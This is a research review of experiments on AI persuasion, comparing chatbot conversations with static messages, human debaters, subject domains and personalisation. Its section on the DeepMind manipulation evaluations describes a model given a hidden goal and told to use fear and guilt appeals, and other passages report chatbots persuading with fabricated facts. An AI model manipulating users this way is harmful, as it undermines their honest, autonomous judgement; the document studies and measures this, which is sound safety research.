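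The studies also differ in ways that have nothing to do with conversation. Hackenburg's static messages moved people 6 to 7 points, more than Argyle's conversations did. This is surprising because Argyle's participants all began opposed or neutral, and in Hackenburg's data people who began opposed moved further than average. The choice of issues may partly explain this. Argyle's team picked two of the most divisive subjects in American politics, while Hackenburg's covered hundreds of positions and chose those for its first experiment partly because public support for them was moderate. GPT-4 was also an older model, and the two teams used different answer scales.

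Smaller effects make a proportional gain harder to detect. If conversation adds 40 to 50 percent to the effect of a static message, it would have added only 1 to 2 points in Argyle's experiments. These could reliably detect differences above about 1.5 points, so they could easily have missed a gain of that size. They should have detected a fixed gain of 3 points, so the results count against conversation adding the same amount everywhere. The results are also slight evidence against a proportional gain, since static messages did better than conversation in some comparisons. Argyle's findings are compatible with those of Hackenburg and colleagues if conversation helps mainly when it gives the model time to say more, although Hackenburg and colleagues present the two as a sharp contrast.

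The Hebrew-language experiment by Havin and Kleinman also assigned format at random, but it was too small to settle the matter.

### What "interactive" can mean

A conversation might persuade better than a leaflet because it can contain more material and answer the recipient's own objections, and because taking part can make the recipient think harder. Most experiments change all three factors together.

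Argyle and colleagues were mainly interested in how much effort recipients put into thinking about a message. They drew on the elaboration likelihood model, a 1980s theory that people who think carefully about an argument change their minds more, and for longer, than people who rely on superficial cues. But careful thought also produces counterarguments, so it can increase resistance.

The motivational interview comes closest to testing the effect of participants' own effort without extra material. The team told GPT-4 not to introduce new arguments, so participants had to persuade themselves. The interview was often less persuasive than a static message.

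Hackenburg's experiments had a similar result. One of the eight strategies, deep canvassing, has the persuader draw out a person's views at length before making any argument. In the first experiment, participants whose model used this strategy without personal information wrote more messages than those whose model concentrated on facts (an average of 7.9 compared with 6.8), but changed their minds less. Facts were the most effective of the eight strategies, and deep canvassing was significantly less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

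Both results suggest that taking part is a poor substitute for hearing reasons, at least when a language model asks the questions. They do not show that effort is useless, because both methods replace arguments with questions, and losing the arguments may hide a benefit from effort.

The value of answering objections is harder to measure. When someone says that a congestion charge would hurt poor drivers and the model replies with figures on who drives into the city, the reply addresses that person's concern and also adds information. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to give some people the same information without fitting it to what they had said, which neither team did.

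### Slowing the model down

The best evidence on the amount of material comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who compared models with human experts in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues by vote, were paid to research them for about eight hours and earned bonuses for persuading people. The models still beat them by 4.6 points.

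The most obvious differences between the models and the debaters were the length and speed of their replies. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

The team tried to close the gap from both sides. On the human side, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

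For the AI side, the team held the models to roughly the debaters' message length and typing speed. Adding a delay was simple, but the models did not follow word limits reliably. The team therefore gave each model a new target every day, which corrected for how long its messages had been so far:

target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the average length the team wanted by the end, *p* is the share of planned conversations already collected, and *M* is the model's average length so far. If the team wanted an average of 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40 percent of conversations, the next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. Averaging 45 words in the remaining conversations would bring the final average back to 51.

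| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | about 3 | −6.0 pp |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | about 4.6 | −4.1 pp |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | −4.2 pp |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | 0 |

The debaters' claim counts in the table are calculated from the reported rise of about 1.6 claims, or 54 percent. The table shows a gap of 6.0 points before coaching because it compares each group with the AI in its own experiment. The main result of 4.6 points compares the debaters with the AI's average across three experiments.

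With the restriction in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted models could still respond to objections, and their conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the unrestricted models. But the total text from the model fell from about 1,900 words to about 350. This is good evidence that the ability to reply does not fully explain the models' effect, and that how much they write matters.

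People's ratings of their partners fit this account. On a 100-point scale, the restriction lowered ratings of argument strength and learning by about 12 points, but ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by only 6 or 7.

The experiment probably exaggerates how far human persuaders would fall behind in other settings. The team disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the debaters' messages, and the debaters couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs could send far more than 54 words at a time. The debaters' eight hours of research were also less useful because they had to type out whatever they used.

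### How much the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that volume matters because it lets a persuader make more factual claims. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with people and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variance in average persuasive effect (*R*² = 0.89). The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 was associated with about the same gain as going from 10 to 20.

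Two results suggest that claims matter, not just length. When the team put the number of claims and the number of words into the same analysis, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, removing the facts affected persuasion, but shortening the replies did not. The claims did not have to be true, since counting only accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than counting all of them (*R*² = 0.75).

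Still, the *R*² of 0.89 is less impressive because it was calculated across 13 averages. People respond very differently to the same conversation, and averaging over hundreds of conversations removes most of that variation. The 13 averages could fall close to a line even if claims explained only a few percent of the differences between individuals.

The team did not randomly assign the number of claims, and the groups also differed in other ways. A champion debater makes more claims than a randomly chosen survey participant, but is probably also better at choosing them, more motivated and more fluent. Within a group, causation may also run the other way, because someone who finds the argument interesting may stay longer and hear more of it.

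The table gives more direct evidence against the account. The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters about 4.6, yet they were equally persuasive. The unrestricted AI made 37 claims and was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted AI. If the same logarithmic relationship held between the coached debaters and the restricted AI, the AI should have been more persuasive by about 3.6 points, which is well outside the confidence interval for the actual difference.

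The debaters therefore got more persuasion out of each claim. With all the groups included, the team's own analysis also put human persuaders 1.4 points ahead of AI at the same number of claims, though the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or people may be more easily convinced by a partner who seems human. In either case, the number of claims can explain much of why the unrestricted AI won without being the only thing that makes a conversation persuasive.

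One advantage of the earlier study of 707 positions is that the team assigned the strategies at random. Telling a model to present facts caused it to make more claims and to be more persuasive, but the instruction may also have changed its tone and choice of arguments. The correlation between claims and persuasion across strategies was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so the data are consistent with anything from a weak to a nearly perfect relationship. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

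Even if more claims do cause more persuasion, the reason is unclear. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim might add a little, that a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing, or that people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If one well-chosen argument is enough to persuade someone, a model that could identify it in advance would not need the other 36 claims. If people respond to the number itself, a long leaflet might persuade them as well as a chatbot would, even if nobody reads it closely.

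Models also write more than people do on non-political topics. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), an interview about an experiment on lifestyle decisions, reports that GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two by a human persuader and made more arguments. It also gave more practical help, such as naming vegan brands or universities, used longer words, agreed with people more often and exchanged more pleasantries. The human persuaders were better at asking questions. Because the AI and the humans differed in so many ways, the number of arguments is only one possible explanation for the AI's advantage. The experiment compared AI with people and did not test conversation against a single message such as a leaflet. The randomised comparisons of format described above all covered political questions, so they cannot show whether a chatbot about vaccination,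 for example, would do better than standard health information.

### Arguing back

People may also behave differently when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino conducted with S. Jung and published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and tried to move them to the opposite view, but some participants believed their partner was a chatbot and others believed it was another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

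In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many said it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in trying to persuade it, and that arguing less made them more open to its view.

This explanation does not depend on the model producing more or better material, since the same kind of model wrote for both groups, although the conversations may have diverged once people began to argue more or less. It also conflicts with the idea that conversation persuades by making people think harder, because here the people who argued less were the ones who changed their minds.

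People may argue less with a partner they think is an AI. This could explain part of the AI's lead over the debaters, but only if people guessed which partners were AI. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell them, but a 294-word reply that arrives in under a second is a strong clue. The restriction removed that clue, and people rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted version. If they also argued with it more, the AI would have lost some of the 4.2 points because it seemed more human, not because its messages were shorter.

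Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that long, fast messages may leave people less opportunity to think of objections. Volume and reduced counterarguing would then be parts of the same process. They point out that opinions formed with little scrutiny usually fade faster, but the AI's effect faded no faster than the human persuaders' effect.

An experiment could separate these explanations by independently varying the length of the replies and what people believe about their partner. If volume is the cause, long replies should persuade more whichever label people see. If reduced arguing is the cause, the AI label should raise persuasion even when replies are short. The exercise question is also very different from immigration policy, and people may be much more willing to argue with a machine about something they care about.

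Tomaino's finding might help explain why a conversation with an AI is more persuasive than one with a person, but the advantage of either over a static message, such as a leaflet, has another cause. Readers can't reply to a leaflet, and the label in these experiments changed who people thought was speaking without changing whether they could reply.

### A fairer static message

Hackenburg's 200-word message was a weak comparison for a nine-minute conversation. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the teacher's video did about as well as a chatbot, which suggests that a strong static message can sometimes be as persuasive as a conversation. A conversation still needs to be tested against a static text that makes as many claims and takes as much time to read.

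Such an experiment would need at least four groups. One would have the conversation and one would read the 200-word message, as before. A third would read the long text. A fourth would read the model's side of a conversation on the same issue with somebody else who started with a similar opinion. The fourth group would see as much material as the conversation group, in the same style, but the answers would address another person's objections.

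If the long text persuaded people as much as the live conversation, the advantage of conversation would come from the amount of material. If the live conversation beat both long texts, taking part or having one's objections answered would also matter. To help separate these last two explanations, another group could write down its objections before reading the long text, which would take effort but provide no answers.

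The main practical difficulty would be getting people to read the long text. Many would skim 1,900 words on housing policy, whereas in a conversation they would get the words in pieces and be prompted to reply after each one. The researcher could show the text in sections and record how long people spend on each. A second version without these controls would also be informative, because if people read everything in a conversation but abandon a long leaflet, holding their attention is one of the advantages of conversation.

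The experiment would need about 1,400 people per group, or 5,500 in all, which is not unusually large. This would give it an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 points, about half the gap between conversation and the short message. The calculation assumes that final opinions have a standard deviation of about 14 points after adjustment for initial opinions, as the standard error in Hackenburg's GPT-4.5 comparison implies.

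## How the effect differs by subject matter

Language models persuade people more on some subjects than on others, but the evidence does not yet support a ranking of broad domains such as health and politics. In the largest direct comparison, the effects were large for investment choices and small or even negative for health, but much of that gap came from the material the researchers compared the model with. Differences within politics are easier to interpret because researchers can keep the conversation and the questions the same while changing the issue.

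The pooled studies could not isolate the effect of subject matter, because subject matter varied together with format and model. Isolating that effect would require testing the same model in the same format on several subjects.

### Policies, funds and supplements

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) came closest to that. The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments covering three domains, with 10,101 people recruited through crowd-working platforms in the UK, the US and India. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025.

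In every experiment, participants gave an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic and gave their view again. They then decided whether to act on it, first in a way that cost nothing and then with money.

| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Support or oppose a national policy | Split a hypothetical £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one | Choose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation |
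| Real or invented | Real policy questions | Invented funds | Invented supplements |
| Free action | Sign a petition | Ask to see a financial adviser | Ask to see a health adviser |
| Action with money | Donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group | Stake a £1 bonus on the chosen split | Give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

About a third of the participants in each domain learned about the topic from six static information cards. The others talked for at least five turns to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. It had one of two sets of instructions, called the manipulative prompt and the plain prompt here. The manipulative prompt told it to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The plain prompt gave it the goal without the tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

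The cards argued for one side too, so the results are relative effects.

### What the model added to the cards

The team divided participants by their starting position. Those who were neutral or already leaned towards the model's side counted as having strengthened their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Those who started on the other side counted as having flipped if they changed sides. The table gives odds ratios for the model relative to the cards, with 95 percent confidence intervals. A ratio of 1 means that the odds were the same for both.

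| Outcome | Prompt | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Manipulative | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| | Plain | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Belief flipped | Manipulative | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| | Plain | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
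| Free action | Manipulative | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| | Plain | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Action with money | Manipulative | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
| | Plain | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

For beliefs, the model had its largest advantage in finance and its smallest in health, where the plain prompt strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. The differences between domains are far too large to be due to chance.

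The order is much less clear for actions. Policy had the largest odds ratio for the free action, and finance had the largest for the action with money. The finance odds ratio (1.52) was 1.31 times the health one (1.16), but the interval for that comparison runs from roughly 0.94 to 1.82, so even this gap could be chance. The actions also differ, because donors give up their money while people who stake a bonus could double it. More than half of the people who had only read the cards chose to stake theirs.

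### How much of the ranking comes from the cards

An odds ratio can be large because the model did well or because the cards did badly. Akbulut and colleagues publish participant counts, so the two can be examined separately. The figures here are percentages of the people in each group.

| | Cards | Plain prompt | Manipulative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief strengthened** | | | |
| Public policy | 47 | 55 | 56 |
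| Finance | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Health | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| **Belief flipped** | | | |
| Public policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Finance | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Health | 46 | 41 | 55 |

With the manipulative prompt, the model strengthened beliefs most often in health (59 percent) and least often in finance (49 percent), the reverse of the published ranking. That ranking uses odds ratios that compare the model with the cards, and finance comes first only because the finance cards strengthened so few people's beliefs. If the finance cards had strengthened beliefs as often as the health cards did, the odds ratio for finance would have been about 0.7 instead of 4.76.

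The case for ranking finance first is stronger when the measure is flipped beliefs, because the model also flipped the largest share of people there. With the manipulative prompt, the model's success rate was higher than the cards' by 30 percentage points in finance and 9 in health. About 10 points of that 21-point difference come from the model's higher success rate in finance, and 11 from the cards' lower success rate there.

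The cards differed in format as well as subject. The health cards were written as reviews from a focus group, with lines about falling asleep in 15 minutes or walking through fog the next morning. The finance cards gave short opinions from analysts, and the policy cards were presented as summaries of top search results. The team acknowledges that the reviews may have appealed to people more, which could partly explain the model's poor showing in health.

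Another possibility is that people with no settled view of two unfamiliar supplements will follow almost any argument, which would leave the model little to add. A group that saw neither the cards nor the model would have helped separate these explanations. Either way, the results don't show that people resist persuasion about health.

The outcome measure may also have reduced the measured effect in finance. To count as having strengthened their belief, finance participants had to move at least half of the money in their less favoured fund into their preferred one. Many people have heard that they should spread their investments, so they might refuse even after hearing good arguments for their preferred fund. People have no similar reason to avoid a strong preference for one sleeping tablet. The rules for a flip also differed slightly, because a health participant who ended exactly on the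 midpoint counted as having flipped, while a policy participant had to cross it.

### A less engaging model

The cards don't explain everything, because the model also seems to have performed worse on health topics. Participants rated several statements about the model from 1 to 5.

| Rating of the model | Prompt | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable | Plain | 4.32 | 4.06 | 2.78 |
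| | Manipulative | 4.36 | 4.21 | 3.32 |
| Helpful | Plain | 4.25 | 3.90 | 2.71 |
| | Manipulative | 4.24 | 4.06 | 3.16 |
| Repetitive | Plain | 3.22 | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| | Manipulative | 3.27 | 3.85 | 3.98 |

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model cautious about health, so it stuck closely to the information in its instructions and became dull to talk to. The invented products may also have contributed. A model can discuss Medicaid, the US public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, using what it has learned about the real programme. It can discuss an invented technology fund using general knowledge of technology companies. But it can discuss an invented sleeping tablet using only the description it was given, and the plain prompt prohibited making anything up.

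The differences between the two prompts fit this explanation. In health, the manipulative prompt raised both the model's ratings and the share of people who changed their beliefs. In policy, where participants already rated the model highly, the prompt had almost no effect on either measure. But the model changed more people's beliefs in finance than in policy, even though participants rated it higher in policy. The quality of the conversation could therefore explain why health came last, but not why finance came first.

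"Health" here means a choice between two invented supplements. It doesn't cover vaccination or whether to see a doctor, and a question about Medicaid, which many people would call a health issue, was in the policy experiments. The finance experiments were even narrower, with one pair of funds for the UK and the US and another for India.

### Differences between countries

Indian participants differed significantly from British or American participants in 22 of 24 statistical tests, while British and American participants differed significantly from each other in 5 of 12. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to take both kinds of action. Americans were more likely than British participants to strengthen their policy beliefs and to donate.

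These tests do not show that the model was more or less persuasive in India, because the team combined the people who had talked to the model with those who had read the cards in each country. Suppose 50 percent of Indian participants and 30 percent of British participants sign a petition, whether they talked to the model or read the cards. The countries then differ by 20 percentage points, but the model has no advantage over the cards in either. To find out whether the model's effect depends on the country, the team would have to compare the model's advantage over the cards between countries.

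The topics also differed, with Indian participants considering farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the legal status of gig workers, and Americans considering public broadcasting, Medicaid and facial recognition. The team sensibly warns that results from one region may not hold in another, but it bases this warning on how often people changed their views or acted, not on how much the model contributed.

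### Use in safety testing

Before the paper appeared, Google published some of these results in the model card and safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. The paper adds detailed results by domain and country, and counts of the manipulative tactics the model used. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a Google DeepMind statement, describes these evaluations as the foundation for how the company tests its models for harmful manipulation. The company has also added an exploratory capability level for manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy it uses to track severe risks from its models.

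A developer that tested only one domain could easily reach the wrong conclusion. With only the supplement task and the plain prompt, it would conclude that the model was less persuasive than a set of cards, while with only the fund task, it would find that the model more than tripled the odds of a changed belief.

King concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another. That is true of the size of the effect, but the experiments tested only one model, so they can't show whether a model that is more persuasive than another in one domain is also more persuasive in the rest. Developers often want to know whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one. If models that did better on funds also did better on policy and supplements, testing in a single domain could be enough to find out. Checking this would require testing several models in every domain.

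The number of manipulative tactics a model uses is a poor measure of how well it persuades. In the policy conversations, the only ones the team analysed this way, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic with the manipulative prompt, compared with 8.8 percent with the plain prompt, but the two prompts changed beliefs at similar rates. Participants were less likely to end up agreeing with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, although it may have turned to those tactics when it was already failing to persuade them.

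### Elections and a ballot measure

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to Bailey and Torres (*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025).

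The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots in this study and a companion study often moved opposition voters by 10 percentage points or more.

Lin's team also found a large effect in the United States, so Americans are not simply harder to persuade. The issue was a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which divided people less along party lines than the presidential race did. A chatbot that argued for the measure raised support among sceptics by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*.

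Either party loyalty or prior knowledge could explain why chatbots persuaded voters less on the presidential race than on the psychedelics ballot measure. By 2024, American voters had been hearing about Trump for years, so a chatbot could tell them little that was new. Most probably knew less about research on psychedelics. The two contests differ in both party loyalty and prior knowledge, so comparing them can't show which one matters.

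### Ten issues in one experiment

The expert-persuader study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared issues more uniformly, using the same format and rating scale for each. The models beat human persuaders on all ten UK policy issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points.

Some of that range must be due to chance. The lead of 3.0 points was statistically significant, so its standard error can't have been much above 1.5 points. If all ten estimates had standard errors of that size, they would typically spread over about 4.7 points even with the same true lead on every issue. The observed range was 6.6 points, so the true lead probably varies between issues, but by less than 6.6 points.

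The range also measures the models' lead over people, not how far the models moved opinion on each issue. The ten issues may differ less than political issues in general, because the debaters picked the ones they expected to argue best.

The models led by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew more. This 1.6-point gap is much smaller than the 5-point gap between people who began fairly opposed and those who began fairly favourable. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the type of human persuader.

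The 5-point gap may come more from the scale than from the people. Suppose a model always moves people 20 percent of the remaining distance to full agreement and a human persuader always moves them 10 percent. Someone who starts at 30 has 70 points to go, so the model moves them 14 points and the human 7, a lead of 7. Someone who starts at 75 has 25 points to go, so the model moves them 5 points and the human 2.5, a lead of 2.5. The model's lead is almost three times as large with the opponent, even though neither persuader is any better with opponents.

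### Two topics by telephone

Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University, who also worked on the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, led a study that assigned the topic at random. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more persuasive* that the team recruited about 4,300 US adults in May and June 2025. Half discussed defence spending with an AI caller, and the other half discussed aid to the poor. Participants answered the same three questions for either topic: whether the spending does more harm than good, whether it should rise or fall, and whether it strengthens democracy.

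People changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor in an experiment with AI calls, according to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. In each call, which lasted two to three minutes, GPT-4o used one of 14 synthetic voices to ask what the person thought and then argue for the opposite view.

The team assigned the topics at random and the calls followed the same plan, so this result is more trustworthy than a comparison of separate studies. The model always argued against the person's own view, so no calls went to people who already agreed with it. But the experiment can't show why people were easier to persuade about defence. Perhaps they feel less strongly about military budgets than about poverty, or know less about them.

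The team mainly asked whether a male voice persuades better than a female one. On average it made no difference, but the voice may have mattered on particular topics. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the team's own summary, reports that female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clash with gender stereotypes, while male voices had no such disadvantage. The reported disadvantage was small and the analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs another test. If it holds up, the effect of subject matter on persuasion depends partly on whether the voice sounds male or female.

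Women also changed their views more than men did, though this may reflect other differences between the men and women in the sample.

### What makes one subject different from another

"Health" and "politics" each combine several characteristics, many of which researchers can measure directly. Five characteristics seem likely to affect persuasion. The entries in this table are rough judgements about the tasks used by Akbulut and colleagues, not measurements.

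| | Policies | Invented funds | Invented supplements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of prior opinion | Often strong | Weak | Weak |
| Prior knowledge | Some | Of investing, not of the funds | Of the complaint, not of the products |
| Supply of checkable facts | Large | Moderate | Small |
| Room to move on the scale | Depends on starting view | Depends on starting view | Depends on starting view |
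| Personal stakes | Varies by policy | A small bonus | A small bonus and a health concern they chose |

The strength of people's prior opinions would explain why the effect was large on the ballot measure and small in the presidential race. It also fits the DeepMind experiments, where the manipulative prompt flipped fewer people on real policies than on invented products. But the plain prompt flipped fewer people on supplements than on policies, even though the supplements did not exist and nobody could have held a firm opinion about them. Weak opinions don't guarantee that a model will persuade people. No study here measured how strongly people held their opinions and then compared issues on that basis.

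The 1.6-point difference in the expert-persuader study is more direct but modest evidence that prior knowledge matters. People who know more about an issue may also care more about it, so even this difference may not be due to knowledge. Akbulut and colleagues gave their finance participants a short test of financial literacy, which could show whether the model's advantage was larger among those who scored lower.

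Within a subject, chatbots are more persuasive when they can use facts. PsyPost reports that Lin's chatbots in Canada and Poland lost more than half of their effect when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. A similar restriction weakened conversations about conspiracy beliefs. But subjects with more available facts don't necessarily produce larger effects. Many facts are available about American presidential candidates, yet the chatbots had little effect on people. The effect may depend on how many relevant facts the person has not already heard, in which case the availability of facts would partly overlap with prior knowledge.

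Room to move is the easiest to adjust for, because researchers record where each person started. They can compare people who began at the same point, or measure change as a share of the distance each person had left to move. The DeepMind study uses the second method to decide whether a belief was strengthened. Any comparison of topics in raw points needs such an adjustment if people support one policy far more than another.

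There is hardly any evidence on how personal stakes change the persuasive effect. Participants in the DeepMind experiments risked a few pounds at most, and no one had to take the supplements. People might examine an argument more carefully when a mistake could lose them their savings or harm their health. But they might also be more anxious for advice and easier to persuade. An experiment could test this by varying the bonus for a good decision while keeping the subject the same.

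Separating these characteristics requires many issues as well as many participants. Suppose that effects vary between issues within a domain with a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly what the range across the ten UK issues suggests. An experiment with one health issue and one political issue could then reliably detect only a difference of at least about 8 points between domains, even with unlimited participants. With 20 issues in each domain, it could detect a difference of 1.8 points. The study of 707 political positions by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues shows that a single project can cover enough issues. Researchers could run a similar study that includes health and money, rate every issue for opinion strength, knowledge and available facts, and test whether the domain still makes a difference when those ratings are equal.

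## Personalisation

Giving a language model information about the person it is trying to persuade seems to add little to its effect on political opinions. The largest experiment found a gain of less than half a percentage point. Some smaller studies reported much larger gains, but most compared personalised messages with messages written for somebody else, or with human persuaders. Few compared a model that had the information with the same model without it.

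### Four practices under one name

Researchers use "personalisation" for four practices that give a model different kinds of information.

| Practice | What the model knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic targeting | The recipient's group | One charity appeal for older, religious, right-leaning men |
| Personality matching | A score on a trait | A phone advertisement for extraverts |
| Facts supplied in advance | Details about one person | A debater who knows an opponent's age, education and party |
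| Memory | What the person said in earlier sessions | A chatbot that recalls yesterday's conversation |

Any conversation involves some adaptation. If a woman tells a chatbot that a congestion charge would hurt her because she drives to night shifts, any competent model will respond to that. Personalisation gives the model information from outside the current conversation. Demographic targeting and personality matching can only estimate what will convince her from what tends to convince people like her. Facts about her supplied in advance can be more specific, but she may not know that the model has them. Memory uses information she gave in earlier conversations, perhaps for another purpose, such as getting help with sleeping during the day.

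### Gains that depend on the comparison

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small experiments with 1,788 people in total. GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote advertisements and political appeals to suit different personality traits or moral values. In the first experiment, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one written for outgoing people and one for reserved people. For each additional standard deviation of extraversion, preference for the outgoing version was 0.40 standard deviations stronger (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.63). In a repeat with 471 people, the figure was 0.29. Matching on agreeableness had no significant effect in either experiment.

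These results show that people prefer a message written for someone like them to one written for their opposite, but they may not prefer it to an ordinary message. Suppose people rate an ordinary advertisement 5 out of 7, a matched one 5 and a mismatched one 4. The matched advertisement scores a point higher than the mismatched one, but a company would gain nothing by using it instead of the ordinary one. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that most of their experiments can't separate a benefit of matching from a penalty for mismatching.

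Only their last experiment included an ordinary advertisement. ChatGPT wrote personalised advertisements for 297 people, each based on the person's most distinctive trait according to personality scores from the earlier studies. For a weekend in Rome, the personalised version scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale, and people said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For a pair of Nike trainers, neither difference was significant. The personalised examples printed for Rome are between 90 and 120 words long and the ordinary one is about 70, so some of the gain could come from the extra detail.

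In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) compared all three kinds of message. They sorted people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant read six short posts for cancer charities, some by GPT-4.5 and some by people, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts addressed the participant's own group, some a contrasting group and some nobody in particular. Posts for a contrasting group were less effective than the general posts in the first experiment, with 658 people, and posts for the participant's own group were more effective than the general posts in the second, with 642.

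Real profiles contain errors, so it matters in practice if a wrong profile makes a message less persuasive. If a correct profile adds one point to the persuasive effect and a wrong one subtracts two, personalisation increases the average effect only when the profile is right more than two-thirds of the time.

The best-known result in this field also depends on which opponents are compared. Salvi and colleagues arranged 600 short debates with 900 Americans, on propositions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents were told the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The team compared each kind of opponent with human opponents who were not given this information.

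| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal facts | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2 percent combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the facts. Dividing one odds ratio by the other (1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.49) isolates the effect of the facts, an increase of about 49 percent. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the increase as 48.7 percent, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent (*P* = 0.07). The original paper had reported the difference as significant (*P* = 0.04) because of a calculation error. Salvi and colleagues now advise caution about attributing GPT-4's advantage to personalisation alone.

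*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared the month after the correction, still misreports the larger figure, 81.2 percent, as the gain over a persuader without personal data. It gives this as a reason for personalising every persuasive text in its own experiment, which therefore can't show whether personalisation helps.

### The same model with and without the information

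The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, in their study of 707 political positions. They tried three methods:

- adding the person's initial rating, and their written reasons for it, to the model's instructions
- training the model on earlier dialogues that included this information and nine demographic and political facts
- using a second model, trained on the same information, to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person

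Personalisation had a small but real effect. Averaged over all three methods, it added 0.43 percentage points (0.22 to 0.64), about a fifth of what the instruction to present facts added. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

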